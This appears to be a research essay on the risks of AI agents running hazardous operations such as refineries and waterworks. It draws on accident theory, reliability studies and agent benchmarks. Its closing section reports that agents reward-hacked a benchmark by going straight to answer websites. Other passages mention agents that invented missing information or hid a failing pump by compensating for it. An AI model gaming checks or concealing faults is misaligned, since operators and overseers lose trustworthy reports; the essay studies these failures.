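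Such pressure can change much faster than the design of a plant. Chemical Processing's *Trevor Kletz Warned Us*, a trade-press column, describes an alarming number of refinery fires since February 2026, about when the Iran war began, and cites warnings by Kletz, an older safety writer, about how pressure distorts decisions on risk. This is an impression rather than a measured accident rate, so the rise may not be real. If it is, the cause lies in how people were running the refineries or in the war itself, because refineries did not become more complex that month.

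### What the refinery figures leave open

A weakness of Wolf's index is that it measures size at least as much as interaction. If every quantity can take the same number of states, ranking refineries by the index gives the same order as ranking them by how many quantities their staff monitor. A bigger refinery has more pipes, valves and seals, so it would have more leaks even if no part ever affected another in an unexpected way.

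Age is also hard to separate from complexity. *Sources of technology failure* (2023) quotes Hopkins, the critic of Perrow's theory, on a study of US refineries in which the largest and most complex plants were also the oldest. Their complexity had built up as owners altered them over the years, but steel also corrodes with age. A convincing test would have to compare complex refineries with simpler ones of the same size and age.

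Wolf counted reportable releases, which can come from one rusty pipe as well as from the system accidents the theory describes. A refinery short of money may also have more releases because it has lost slack, as Wolf thinks, or because it has put off repairs, and the 2002 result fits either explanation.

Perrow placed chemical plants in the complex, tightly coupled quarter of his chart, and refineries are much like them. Wolf therefore compared plants within that quarter, and did not compare refineries with systems elsewhere on the chart, such as assembly lines. Wolf's index is built from refinery equipment, so it cannot be applied to a railway, an airline or a hospital.

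Sammarco's lighting test does not fill these gaps, because it involved no accidents. He also set a fairly low threshold, accepting a count if its correlation with the volunteers' ratings exceeded 0.25, where 1 is a perfect match. Neither he nor Wolf estimates how much more likely an accident becomes when a task has six signs of complexity instead of two, which is what a rater would most like to know.

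### What the accident records contain

Wolf had good reason to count releases rather than disasters. Suppose a given refinery has an explosion that kills a dozen people once in a thousand years. Seventy refineries over five years make 350 refinery-years, so the expected number of such explosions is 0.35, and the chance of seeing none is about 70 per cent. If the risk were twice as high at the more complex half of the refineries, the chance of seeing none would still be about 59 per cent. A researcher who counted only these explosions would most likely find none, whether Perrow was right or wrong.

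A 1996 rule requires US companies that handle dangerous chemicals to file risk plans and accident histories with the Environmental Protection Agency. The filings cover about 15,000 facilities, according to Rosenthal, Kleindorfer and Elliott (2006) in *Predicting and Confirming the Effectiveness of Systems for Managing Low-Probability Chemical Process Risks*. Because the filings include plants with and without accidents, researchers can calculate an accident rate per plant. Rosenthal and colleagues found no significant trend in accidents or injuries between 1995 and 1999, although the US workplace safety agency had projected that its own 1992 rule would cut the risk by 80 per cent within six to ten years. Records of major accidents in the European Union showed no clear fall either.

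Rosenthal and colleagues conclude that many firms never put an effective safety management system in place. A supporter of Perrow could take the same flat line as evidence that a plant's design determines its accident rate and that better management hardly changes it. The figures can't show which reading is right, because the filings don't measure management quality or plant complexity. Rosenthal and colleagues propose a more promising method, which is to survey the management of plants that had an accident and of plants that had none. Researchers could study complexity the same way, and the comparison would meet Perrow's complaint about investigators who ignore the plants that ran safely.

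The European Commission's database of chemical accidents, eMARS, holds reports that national authorities submit on major accidents and near misses. In *Analysing accidents and lessons learned*, Wood (2018) examined the lessons in 108 reports from 2011 to 2017. In about 40 per cent of them, the lessons were purely technical and concerned failures such as a hole in a tank. Only 18 included lessons about the organisation, such as its staffing or leadership. Wood doubts that so many major accidents came from a one-off technical mistake, and thinks it more likely that the people writing the reports lacked the tools or training to look further.

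Finnish reports in Wood's study stood out for recording organisational causes, which Wood attributes to the template that Finnish investigators fill in. Counts of such accidents by country would therefore partly reflect differences in templates. It's also hard to compare periods. An earlier European review found management failures behind more than 85 per cent of reported accidents, while about 60 per cent of the reports Wood read drew lessons about management or organisation. The two reviews asked different questions, so the lower figure doesn't show that management improved.

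The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) investigates single accidents in much more depth, so its reports are the best source on how an accident happened but a poor one on how often such accidents occur. In its report on a 2012 fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, the CSB listed 125 significant incidents at US refineries that year, according to Pop History Dig, a history website. That is far more than a small agency can investigate in depth, and it naturally picks the worst.

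Even a thorough investigation's findings depend on how the investigator thinks accidents happen. Thammongkol (2014), in *The System Theoretic Accidental Analysis of A Crude Unit Refinery Fire Incident*, reanalyzed the Richmond fire using Leveson's method, which treats an accident as a failure of control at every level from the pipe to the regulator. The analysis found weaknesses in the refinery's and the regulators' controls that the company's own report had not clearly described. A researcher who coded the fire for a database from the company's report alone would miss those weaknesses.

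Many smaller events are never recorded. ABS Group's *Selected Performance Model Findings for Refinery Fire and Explosion Incident*, a consultancy's list of findings from one investigation, includes a management system that probably led staff to under-report incidents and near misses. Under-reporting lowers the totals and can also make a careless plant that reports few leaks look safer than a careful one that reports every leak. A statistical test based on those reports would then produce the same wrong result.

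For rating tasks, the most serious gap in accident databases is that they don't record how often staff did each job without harm. Without that figure, a researcher can't tell whether changing a chlorine dose is riskier than rescheduling maintenance. AI agents could help fill this gap, because software can log every command it sends, including those that cause no harm. An operator who keeps these logs and records each task's complexity beforehand will have the denominator for calculating accident rates that Wolf lacked.

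### Two readings of the Texas City explosion

On 23 March 2005, a series of explosions at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers and injured 180 others. Staff were restarting a unit after a shutdown when a distillation tower flooded with liquid hydrocarbons. The pressure rose too high, and the liquid shot out of a vent stack.

The operators had no way of knowing how full the tower was. *Sources of technology failure* explains that the instrument measured the level only up to ten feet, the highest the liquid should have reached. Above that, there was only an alarm, which staff routinely ignored. The liquid rose past 80 feet and then to the top.

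In this account, the accident resembles Three Mile Island, where an indicator also failed to show what operators most needed to know. França and Hollnagel (2025) take a similar view in *Reanalysing the BP Texas City Refinery Accident With the FRAM*. They used a method that traces how ordinary variations in people's work can combine, and they argue that traditional risk assessment, which suits linear systems, overlooked the complex interactions at the refinery.

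Many of the failures the CSB found were simple. Supervisors knew before the start-up that the level instrument had problems, yet they signed off on equipment checks that nobody had done. The drum that received the overflow released flammable material straight into the air. It had never been connected to a flare, which would have burned the material off, since it was built in the 1950s. Amoco, the previous owner, replaced the drum with an identical one in 1997, although its own safety standards recommended adding a flare when it did so. The CSB also blamed cost-cutting and disregard for warning signs, and thought the workers were probably tired, according to Safety+Health's *A ‘significant and disturbing trend’*.

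BP then set up an outside panel, which included Leveson and Rosenthal. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) opened its report with "Process safety accidents can be prevented." This directly contradicts Perrow, at least if Texas City was the kind of accident he had in mind.

Perrow's essay in The Montreal Review, *Normal Accidents Living with High Risk Technologies*, describes a normal accident as one in which everyone tries very hard to play safe but an unexpected interaction of failures defeats them. An accident in which people signed for checks that nobody had done does not fit this definition, because those people were not trying very hard. The definition is so strict that Perrow excludes both Chernobyl and Fukushima. He also recalls expecting, in 1984, a major nuclear disaster within ten years. Those two happened within three decades, so he was right that such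 plants would have disasters, but they were not the kind his theory explains.

Neglect does not fully explain the Texas City explosion either. About two years later, the United Steelworkers, the union for many refinery workers, surveyed refineries and received 51 responses. The union called conditions like those at Texas City "pervasive", Safety+Health reports. A union has reasons to overstate such problems, but if it was even roughly right, many refineries had similar conditions and did not explode. Neglect made an explosion likely somewhere, but it happened in that tower on that day because of how particular failures combined.

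The two interpretations are therefore compatible. Poor maintenance and management caused the failures, which built up unnoticed because an instrument could not show the real level. A rater working before the accident could have recorded the instrument's ten-foot limit under "indirect information", because it was part of the design. But none of Perrow's signs would have revealed that checks had not been done. An AI agent filling the tower would have had the same useless level reading as the operators, and would have found everything in order in the maintenance record.

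### Faults that someone already knew about

Many accidents besides Texas City had familiar causes. The CSB traced the Richmond fire to a pipe thinned by a type of corrosion common in refineries. In 2001, a sulphuric acid tank exploded at the Motiva refinery in Delaware and killed a worker. Inspectors had called for a full internal inspection in three consecutive annual reports. Three weeks before the explosion, an operator reported holes in two tanks, and the company looked into the report but made no repairs.

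*Machine Failing*, the 2024 study of software in military accidents, applies the same argument to a system that is plainly complex and tightly coupled. In the last days of the 1991 Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile struck a US barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. A Patriot air defence system failed to intercept the missile because a timing error in the software made its tracking less precise the longer the computer ran. Technical specialists knew about the error and had written a patch, but they had not treated it as urgent because they didn't expect anyone to run the computer for so long without restarting it. *Machine Failing* concludes that the accident was not "normal", since people understood the cause and had a fix.

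That classification seems right, but tight coupling can turn a well-known fault into a disaster just as it can an unknown one. The crew could not delay the missile while they looked for a software error. In an office system, the same error might have led to a wrong figure and a restart.

The Patriot's record in the 2003 Iraq War is more mixed. Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18C, killing three people, and an American F-16 pilot destroyed a Patriot battery whose radar had locked on to the plane. The Navy case fits Perrow's theory quite well. Several radars close together were following the same aircraft, and their pulses produced false missile tracks that designers would have struggled to foresee. This effect played no part in the other two cases. The system had trouble telling friendly aircraft from hostile ones, which its operators and the pilots who flew near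 it already knew. *Machine Failing* attributes the persistence of such faults to a development process that waited until the end, when changes had become expensive, to involve the soldiers who would use the software. The study's cases were chosen to compare theories, so they cannot show what share of military accidents are normal accidents.

*Machine Failing* also shows how hard it can be to classify an accident afterwards. In 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board, after its crew reported that the climbing aircraft was descending. In one reconstruction, the ship's computer had given the airliner a new track number and assigned the old one to a US Navy plane that was landing. The crew, still using the old number, would then have received the wrong plane's data. Some accounts call this a freak occurrence, but *Machine Failing* argues that the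 designers should have foreseen the risk of changing numbers automatically and built in an alert. Someone coding the accident for a database could defend calling it either a freak occurrence or a design failure.

Whether a hazard was "anticipated" depends on whose knowledge counts. In 1998 an explosion at Esso's gas plant at Longford, Australia, killed two people and cut Melbourne's gas supply for 19 days. Technicians had restarted a flow of warm oil into an extremely cold heat exchanger, and the brittle metal cracked. *Safety and accident analysis* (2019) follows Hopkins's account, in which experts at Exxon, the parent company, had long known of this hazard. But the plant's procedures did not cover it, no engineering expert was on site, and the people at the controls were taken by surprise.

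Accidents like Longford are an argument for giving agents some kinds of work. An agent with access to the company's engineering files might have found the warning about cold metal while the technicians were deciding what to do. It would have needed permission to search the files and advise the technicians, but not to open a valve.

### How much weight the ratings can bear

There is little evidence for the complexity rating. Wolf's results are consistent with Perrow's prediction, but they cover only one industry and don't separate the effect of complexity from those of size, age and money. A rater should not turn a score of six out of eight into a probability, or treat a task with four signs as riskier than a task with three. The score is more useful as a list of things to investigate. A low score deserves even less trust, because a simple task can still kill someone if it is done next to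 a corroded tank.

The coupling rating is more dependable, because the main reason for it is not statistical. If harm begins before people can undo a wrong command, they are too late, whether the agent sent it because of an interaction nobody foresaw or a fault that has been on a repair list for months. However, the rating relies on time estimates, which can be wrong. At Texas City, a rater who assumed that the level instrument worked and that people obeyed the alarm would have estimated that they would notice the problem within a few minutes.

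Raters should therefore also ask what is already wrong with the equipment the task depends on, a question Perrow's lists leave out. They can ask about overdue inspections, open repair requests, missing software patches, and alarms that staff have learned to ignore. They should then estimate the time to notice as if any doubtful instrument were missing. Because a signature proved worthless at Texas City, someone should inspect the most important instruments in person.

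A long run without accidents is a poor reason to relax a rating. *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* observes that no such record can rule out a future normal accident, which makes the theory hard to disprove. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, which believed that accidents were preventable, warned that years without accidents can make people complacent. An operator whose agent has adjusted a process for a year without harm has learned something about the agent's everyday performance, but very little about an event that might happen once in a thousand years.

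## Whether good organisation can make up for a dangerous system

In the mid-1980s, the high-reliability researchers at Berkeley were drawn to aircraft carriers and air traffic control by their long runs without accidents, although such runs are weak evidence about rare disasters. If good organisation kept these systems safe, an operator might let an agent do a complex, tightly coupled task and rely on careful working practices to prevent accidents. This reasoning holds only if those practices produced the safety and still work when software does part of the job.

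### What the Berkeley researchers saw

*The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes flight operations on US Navy aircraft carriers. The researchers followed two ships, under four captains in all, from training off California to the South China Sea. Almost the whole crew of a carrier changes about every forty months, and nobody on board knows every task needed to fly the aircraft safely. Much of the method is unwritten, and newcomers learn it from long-serving petty officers and constant training, which continues even on deployment. When one ship lost two weeks of preparation to save money, it had to finish training during a demanding exercise, and the researchers thought the risks were visibly higher.

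The best-documented practice is setting the cables that stop an aircraft landing on a carrier. Four engines control the cables, and a separate team sets each engine by hand for the aircraft's weight. A setting that is too heavy can pull out the aircraft's tailhook, and one that is too light can let the aircraft roll off the deck. Up to a dozen people around the ship listen to the settings and react to anything that sounds wrong. By April 1987 the USS Enterprise had handled 250,000 of these landings, which took about a million settings, with no recorded loss of an aircraft from a wrong setting. Experienced staff guessed that the whole fleet had had six or seven serious errors in twenty years.

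Those figures show how rarely an error went uncorrected, but not how much the dozen listeners contributed, because crews did not record wrong settings that someone corrected in time. If the teams hardly ever made a mistake, the listeners had little to catch.

The researchers were also surprised by how authority worked on the flight deck. Low-ranking sailors may abort a landing, must halt flights if they see a danger, and are not penalised for being wrong. Roberts adds in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, a later history of the project, that authority passed to experts only in emergencies and busy periods, while routine decisions followed the hierarchy. SINTEF, a research organisation, reports that spare air traffic controllers would join a busy colleague as an extra pair of eyes. It also reports that people in these organisations admitted mistakes and proposed changes to flawed procedures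 because they expected something to come of it.

The third case was at Pacific Gas and Electric, a Californian utility. It was the company's power grid according to the 1987 article, and its Diablo Canyon nuclear station according to Roberts. Roberts also acknowledges that the team studied only parts of larger organisations. The nuclear station, for instance, was entangled with its owner, its regulator and local politics, and a well-run control room cannot make up for what goes wrong outside it.

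Karl Weick, who joined the Berkeley group early on, and Kathleen Sutcliffe condensed the research into five principles in their book *Managing the Unexpected* (2001). The practices below come from SINTEF's summary of the book and from the carriers, except for the example goal in the first row, which is invented.

| Principle | Meaning | A practice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preoccupation with failure | Treat a small error as a symptom | State goals as events that must not happen, such as "no untreated water leaves the works" |
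| Reluctance to simplify | Distrust the first neat explanation | Ask people from different trades to interpret the same reading |
| Sensitivity to operations | Watch normal running closely | Have several people listen to every cable setting |
| Commitment to resilience | Expect errors and contain them | Run each unit below capacity so that it can take over another's work |
| Deference to expertise | Let whoever knows most decide | In a crisis, find the person who can solve the problem, whoever is accountable for it |

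### Were these systems complex and tightly coupled?

Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, argue that the Berkeley researchers had mostly studied systems with plenty of slack. Rochlin and colleagues had themselves noted that air traffic controllers stay well within their limits by following fixed rules, such as keeping aircraft five miles apart. An aircraft carrier in peacetime can delay or divert aircraft, or cancel flying in bad weather.

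The objection is convincing for air traffic control but only half right for aircraft carriers. A carrier's daily flying schedule has slack, so it is loosely coupled, but its landings are tightly coupled, which is why the sailor on deck may stop one without asking. The crew's practices seem to have helped with both. Rating the two tasks separately, as with the waterworks, removes much of the disagreement.

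Leveson and colleagues also doubt that other organisations can copy the practices. The organisations in the Berkeley research knew their technology almost completely, changed it slowly, and had safety as a main purpose or close to one. A chemical company exists to sell chemicals, and its managers have to balance safety against output. An operator who brings in AI agents also loses some of that stability, especially if the supplier replaces the underlying model every few months.

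The researchers also picked organisations with good records and looked for what they had in common, so they could not tell whether organisations with bad records did the same things. Roberts acknowledges this flaw and says that most later research shares it. The practices may well reduce the danger, but these studies cannot establish by how much.

### Near-accidents in the US nuclear force

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested Perrow's theory on the US nuclear force. He chose it as a hard test because its public safety record was excellent, but he found several serious incidents around the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

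Arms Control Wonk's *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (2010) quotes an example from the Cuban missile crisis. When the crisis began, an Atlas missile at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California was due for a test flight. Crews were fitting nuclear warheads to the missiles around it. At four in the morning on 26 October, the base launched the test missile on its original schedule, without further orders from Washington, where leaders were focused on Cuba and did not know about the launch. The base had proper approval, but it dated from before the crisis. An agent working through a list of approved jobs could easily do the same, for instance by starting a routine pump test an hour after another pump has failed.

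Backup systems also failed during the Cold War. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation describes an incident in which the air defence command and the bomber command lost all contact. Several supposedly independent lines connected them, but all ran through one relay station in Colorado, where a motor had overheated. Bomber crews across the country started their engines before a B-52 flying near Greenland radioed that no attack had taken place.

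Strict discipline did not prevent such failures. SINTEF reports Sagan's finding that discipline could encourage secrecy and sometimes cover-ups, because units wanted to protect their reputation. *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* reproduces a passage in which he says that the problems reflect "the inherent limits of organizational safety" rather than incompetence, and that the military did better than anyone should reasonably have expected.

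No nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident, and Leveson and colleagues point out that readers can take these near-misses as proof of either luck or good defences. Sagan's evidence shows that an organisation can have a clean public record while its safeguards fail repeatedly, but not that a disaster was bound to come.

### When extra checks make things worse

Perrow thought that backups and extra checks not only add complexity but also encourage people to take risks. Sagan developed the point in an article on guards at nuclear sites, *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). In *With safety and security, more can be less*, Norman (2004) lists Sagan's three reasons why extra safeguards can make a system less safe. One cause can disable all the backups together, people check less carefully when they know that others will check too, and people who feel safer take more chances. Norman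 illustrates the second reason with NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed, apparently because someone had installed switches upside down, even though more than a hundred people had taken part in its reviews. He adds a fourth reason, that conscientious workers bypass precautions that stop them getting the job done.

The evidence on guards is thin. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated a growing security force and found support for two of Sagan's three effects, including failure from a common cause. In *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn replies that Sagan's arguments show only that the number of guards needs careful thought, and that extra guards might still bring a substantial benefit.

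Leveson and colleagues argue that redundancy protects against parts that fail at random, particularly in loosely coupled systems, but does little against a design mistake, which every copy will contain. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, managers were reassured by the second rubber seal behind the first, although cold weather could make both fail. A second agent is therefore useful for catching a slip such as a mistyped dose, but much less useful when both agents misunderstand the plant in the same way.

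### Central control and local discretion

Even an organisation with excellent staff faces Perrow's dilemma, which is that complex systems need local decisions but tightly coupled systems need central control. The people nearest an unfamiliar fault need freedom to improvise, but central control usually relies on orders or drills fixed in advance. Local staff who improvise may take conflicting actions, while those who follow the drill may quickly do the wrong thing.

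Weick replied that a shared culture can achieve much of what central control does, because people who have absorbed the same habits and stories will make compatible decisions without detailed orders. The gas leak at the Snorre A platform partly supports this. According to SINTEF, managers on shore handed their authority to the platform manager, and the crew improvised a plan that was not in any emergency procedure. However, everyone on the platform still worked to a single plan, so authority there remained central.

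Culture can also fail quickly. Before the submarine USS Greeneville hit a Japanese fishing boat, two crew members whose duties included questioning the captain did not do so. According to APSF Newsletter (2003), a publication on patient safety in anaesthesia, the submarine went from high to low reliability within hours.

Leveson and colleagues are sceptical of local discretion for another reason. Operators have sometimes prevented accidents by breaking a procedure, but others have often caused accidents that way, and usually only hindsight shows whether breaking it was right. The sailor who stops a landing avoids this difficulty because few other aircraft are nearby, so stopping is almost always safe. That may not be true at a busy airport, where pilots have broken off a landing and come too close to an aircraft taking off on a crossing runway. They could see their own danger but lacked information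 about the other runway. Perrow's dilemma is therefore partly a problem of getting the right information to the person who must decide, and software might help.

### Giving the practices to agents

Xian, Gabison and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles*, propose that engineers borrow from the study of organisations when they design agents. They count an organising principle as constructive if, over a chosen set of tasks,

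*average score with the principle > average score with a baseline principle.*

An operator could at least test the analogy this way. But an average is a poor measure for hazardous work, because a practice that prevents one disaster in a thousand years would barely change the average. Xian and colleagues call their proposals preliminary and support them mainly with parallels between firms and groups of agents.

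Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026), in *The Six Sigma Agent*, cite high-reliability research and build a system around redundancy, one of the practices it describes. Their software splits a job into small steps, gives each step to several AI models and takes the most common answer. If each of five models is wrong 5 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority will be wrong on roughly 0.1 per cent of steps. Patel and colleagues, who work for the agent company Lyzr, tried the system on financial documents, customer requests and contracts, and report that it was 14,700 times more reliable than a single agent. That figure may come more from calculation than from the trial, because dividing 5 per cent by their target of 3.4 errors per million gives the same number.

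The assumption of independence is doubtful, since agents built on the same model tend to share its errors. Voting also suits only some work, because Patel and colleagues require each step to have one correct answer that someone can check. Extracting a sum from an invoice qualifies, but working out why a reactor is behaving strangely usually does not.

Carrier crews notice when a situation is new because they know the normal routine so well that a deviation stands out. An agent has one advantage over them: it can read every log entry as carefully at three in the morning as at noon. But Patel and colleagues report a 2025 analysis in which agents acted before they had enough information and filled in missing items instead of admitting uncertainty. Newer models may do this less. Patel and colleagues also describe a method that helps expose made-up answers by putting the same question to a model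 several times and checking whether the answers agree in meaning. However, a model that misreads a new fault the same way every time would pass this check.

An operator can reduce the problem by listing conditions under which the agent must stop, such as a sensor that sends no data or a reading outside the recorded range, but the list covers only the kinds of new situation that someone anticipated.

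**Stopping and deferring** is the easiest practice to transfer, because an engineer can give an agent a stop command that it can use without anyone's permission. As at the busy airport, stopping protects people only if the stopped state is safe. The agent also needs someone to defer to who understands the plant and can act in time. Training and instructions can give an agent the equivalent of sailors' freedom from blame. If they reward it for finishing jobs but not for justified halts, it will probably halt too seldom. This is an inference from how people behave and how developers train models, and an operator could check it by staging faults and counting the halts.

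An agent has no career to protect, which removes one of the motives for the cover-ups Sagan found. But it can't report an error it hasn't recognised, so the log of its commands should also include every correction staff make. The carriers' records left such corrections out. Agents may also be poor at challenging each other. Patel and colleagues cite experiments from 2024 in which agents working in groups changed their behaviour to fit the group's consensus. An agent assigned to question another's decision could fail to do so, like the crew of the Greeneville.

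Crew members on aircraft carriers pass on lessons through sea stories when they change ships. Agents can share lessons faster, since an operator can copy one agent's notes to all the others overnight. Experimental evidence supports the use of such notes. In work from 2023 that Patel and colleagues describe, agents that wrote notes on their failed attempts solved 91 per cent of a set of programming problems, compared with 80 per cent for GPT-4, a leading model of the time. But programming problems give quick and clear feedback. A waterworks may never find out whether a slightly low dose made anyone ill, so its agent could record the wrong lesson and pass it to every other site.

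Lessons can also outlive their purpose. Roberts retells a story, probably apocryphal, about a gun crew on the eve of the Second World War in which one man always stood aside with his fist clenched. Nobody knew why until a veteran explained that he was holding the horses, which the crew no longer had. Someone should be responsible for deleting advice from an agent's notes when it concerns equipment that is no longer there.

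People on an aircraft carrier learn one another's jobs, so they can often tell what a colleague is about to do. An AI agent, unlike an autopilot, can explain itself in plain language, but an explanation helps only if it lets people judge the action. *Risks Out-of-Control When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate* (Woods, 2025) reports a study in which an AI system's explanations did not improve the joint performance of people and machine. The AI's help was useful on some problems and harmful on others, depending on their difficulty.

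### Coordination during a disruption

David Woods, an engineer who studies how people work with automation, thinks designers concentrate too much on what an agent can do alone. He focuses on joint activity, in which several people and machines depend on one another's actions. An agent may cooperate well while everything goes to plan, but when something unexpected happens, everyone has to revise what they are doing and keep track of how the others have revised it. Woods recalls the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1950 warning about literal-minded machines, which cannot tell when their model of the world no longer fits it.

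Woods's main evidence is a 2025 study by Rayo and colleagues, who reanalysed 18 aviation incidents and accidents. Automatic systems sometimes counteracted the crew's attempts to recover. Some compensated for a fault in another system, which hid the fault and let the aircraft drift into an unusual state that was harder to recover from. Control then passed to the pilots late and abruptly. Crews also struggled to work out which system controlled what.

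These incidents involved cockpit automation, so they apply to AI agents only by analogy, though the analogy is fairly close for an agent that keeps a process steady. Suppose a dosing pump at the waterworks is wearing out and the agent keeps raising its setting to hold the chlorine level. The staff see a normal level until the pump reaches its limit, and then have to deal with a failing pump and falling chlorine at the same time. A good agent would report the rising setting early. The operator should require this explicitly, because the chlorine reading will still look normal.

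Cemri and colleagues (2025), cited by Patel and colleagues, analysed over 1,600 recorded runs of multi-agent software and found 14 types of failure, including agents working at cross purposes and failing to check results. They concluded that better models alone would not fix all of these, since an organisation of capable individuals can still fail if it is badly structured. The runs used the models of the time and did not involve physical plants, but they show more directly than evidence from cockpits that poor coordination is a problem for agents.

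Woods recommends testing agents and people together by disrupting work already under way, then watching whether they can coordinate and later resume it. A trial in which nothing goes wrong would miss most of the problems that concern Woods. An operator could adapt this test to any task it is considering. At the waterworks, it might take a pump out of service and falsify the analyser reading while the agent is halfway through a dose change.

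### Could agents ease Perrow's dilemma?

An agent could in principle combine local detail with central direction. At the waterworks, the person at the pumps may not know the current chlorine dose, and the person setting the dose may not know that someone is about to change the pump speed. An agent can track both. Copies of it at several sites can also work from the same instructions, which is a little like the shared culture Weick described, but without the years of storytelling needed to build it. Perrow feared that tightly coupled systems would require harsh discipline over the people in them, but software can follow strict rules without subjecting people to that discipline.

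This hope is plausible, but it rests on reasoning rather than tests. It also assumes that the local detail is in the computer. When the Navy tried to install a system called ZOG on the carrier USS Carl Vinson, it needed almost complete knowledge of how the ship worked. Rochlin and colleagues judged this knowledge nearly impossible to collect without a major special effort, because so much of it existed only in what people did. Modern agents can learn from far messier records than ZOG could, but a technician who hears that a bearing sounds wrong may still not write it down.

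Giving every agent plant-wide information also connects parts of the plant that used to be separate, which is itself a sign of complexity. Designers of agent teams face the same dilemma in software. Xian and colleagues compare two designs for medical agents. One gathers opinions from specialist agents and can adapt to the case, while the other sends each case through a fixed series of steps, which makes errors easier to trace and rules easier to enforce.

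The harder part of the dilemma concerns authority. Central instructions are written before the surprise, and when readings at one site contradict them, someone has to decide whether the agent may depart from them. Faster communication does not remove the need for that decision. An agent that always follows its instructions will repeat the Vandenberg launch, but one that departs from them freely may clash with every other agent and person in the plant.

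An agent avoids most of this difficulty if it only passes information between sites and leaves the command to a person, or if it can issue only commands that move the plant towards a safe state. At the waterworks, closing the outlet does that as long as the reserve tank is full. If the tank is empty, closing the outlet leaves the town without water for drinking or fighting fires, and keeping it open may send out water that makes people ill. Even if the agent had every reading in the plant, someone would still need to have decided which of those harms to risk.

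## How often agents fail at operational work

An operator that has decided which harms to risk still needs to know how often an agent would cause them. The usual measure is the average success rate, the share of tasks an agent completes correctly. This rate doesn't show whether failures are predictable. Suppose two agents each set 98 of 100 chlorine doses correctly. If one fails only when the river is muddy, staff can take over on those days, but if the other fails at random, they won't know when to step in. The average also gives every failure the same weight, whether it makes the water taste of chlorine or makes a town ill.

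*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures four properties that engineers look for in aviation, nuclear power and similar fields. An agent is consistent if it gets the same result each time it repeats a task, and robust if it copes with faults and changed conditions. It is predictable if its stated confidence shows which tasks it got wrong. Safety, in the paper's narrow sense, depends on how often the agent breaks a rule and how serious the consequences are.

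### Four dimensions of reliability

The researchers tested agents built on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. One set of tasks, GAIA, has 165 questions that require web browsing, working with files and several steps of reasoning. The other, τ-bench, simulates an airline's customer service. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 tasks because the other 24 contained errors. Each agent attempted each task five times. In further runs, the researchers reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data, or made tools fail 20 per cent of the time.

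The study's public scoreboard, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, has these scores:

| Measure | How to read it | Lowest and highest of the 15 agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average success | Share of tasks completed | 16.7% and 80.0% |
| Same outcome when repeated | 1 = always the same, 0 = half successes, half failures | 0.55 and 0.87 |
| Same kinds of action | 1 = identical | 0.77 and 0.90 |
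| Same order of actions | 1 = identical | 0.58 and 0.78 |
| Coping with failing tools | 1 = no loss of success | 0.81 and 1.00 |
| Coping with reworded instructions | 1 = no loss of success | 0.76 and 0.96 |
| Confidence separates successes from failures | 1 = perfectly, 0.5 = no better than chance | 0.54 and 0.75 |
| Keeping to the rules | Share of tasks with no rule broken | 0.67 and 0.99 |

The score for repeating an outcome comes from a short formula:

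*consistency on a task = (2 × share of successful runs − 1)²*

An agent that succeeds in all five runs scores 1, one that succeeds in four scores 0.36, and one that succeeds in three scores 0.04. An agent that fails all five also scores 1, because the formula measures only whether the runs have the same outcome. A consistent failure is easier to manage than an occasional one, since the operator can keep that task from the agent. The researchers turned off deliberate randomness in the models where they could, so agents may vary more in normal use.

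Across repeated runs, agents were more consistent in the kinds of action they took than in the order they took them. Order hardly matters when an agent is looking up flights, but in a plant the safety of a command can depend on it, as with the pump inspections at the waterworks.

Most agents handled failing tools well, but some did noticeably worse when the same instruction was worded differently. It would be sensible to test an agent on requests as the night shift phrases them, as well as on the manual's wording.

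The most discouraging scores are for predictability, the chance that an agent was more confident about a task it completed than about one it failed. The most accurate agent, which completed 80 per cent of tasks, scored 0.54, barely better than the 0.5 expected by chance. Such an agent can't be relied on to work alone and ask for help when it is unsure, because it was hardly less sure when it was wrong.

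For safety, Rabanser and colleagues multiply how often an agent broke a rule by how severe the violations were:

*safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a broken rule × average severity)*

One agent broke a rule in 6 per cent of its tasks, with an average severity of 0.53 out of 1, and still scored 0.97. The researchers keep safety out of their overall score because an average can hide a rare catastrophe. Their severity scale has a similar weakness. A minor violation counts as 0.25 and the worst possible one as 1, so four minor violations weigh as much as one of the worst. An operator of a hazardous plant would do better to count dangerous commands separately.

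The overall score, which combines the other three dimensions, ranged from 0.69 to 0.87. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability improved only slightly over two years in which accuracy rose steeply. The small improvement is partly an effect of the scale, since an agent that nearly always fails scores high on consistency. The best agent fell short of 1 by 0.13 and the worst by 0.31, a considerable difference. All three companies have since released newer models.

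Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan say in *New Paper* that reliability would stop being a separate concern in high-stakes autonomous work only when accuracy reached 99.9 to 99.999 per cent. They acknowledge that a straight-line projection would bring agents to perfect reliability in three years, but they doubt it because they expect each tenfold cut in unreliability to be about as hard as the one before. They present this expectation as a guess about future research.

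Handling airline refunds and web research is very different from operating pumps and circuit breakers, so the scores don't transfer to a plant. An operator can still use the same measures on a simulator by staging the same fault five times, rewording the instructions, disconnecting a sensor, and comparing the agent's confidence with the result.

### Agents that cheat

When the researchers checked their GAIA tests, they found many cases in which an agent had gone straight to a website that held the answers, and they have since blocked such sites. Looking up the answers this way is reward hacking, in which an agent passes the check on its work without doing the work as intended. It can be harder to catch than an ordinary mistake because the result looks correct.

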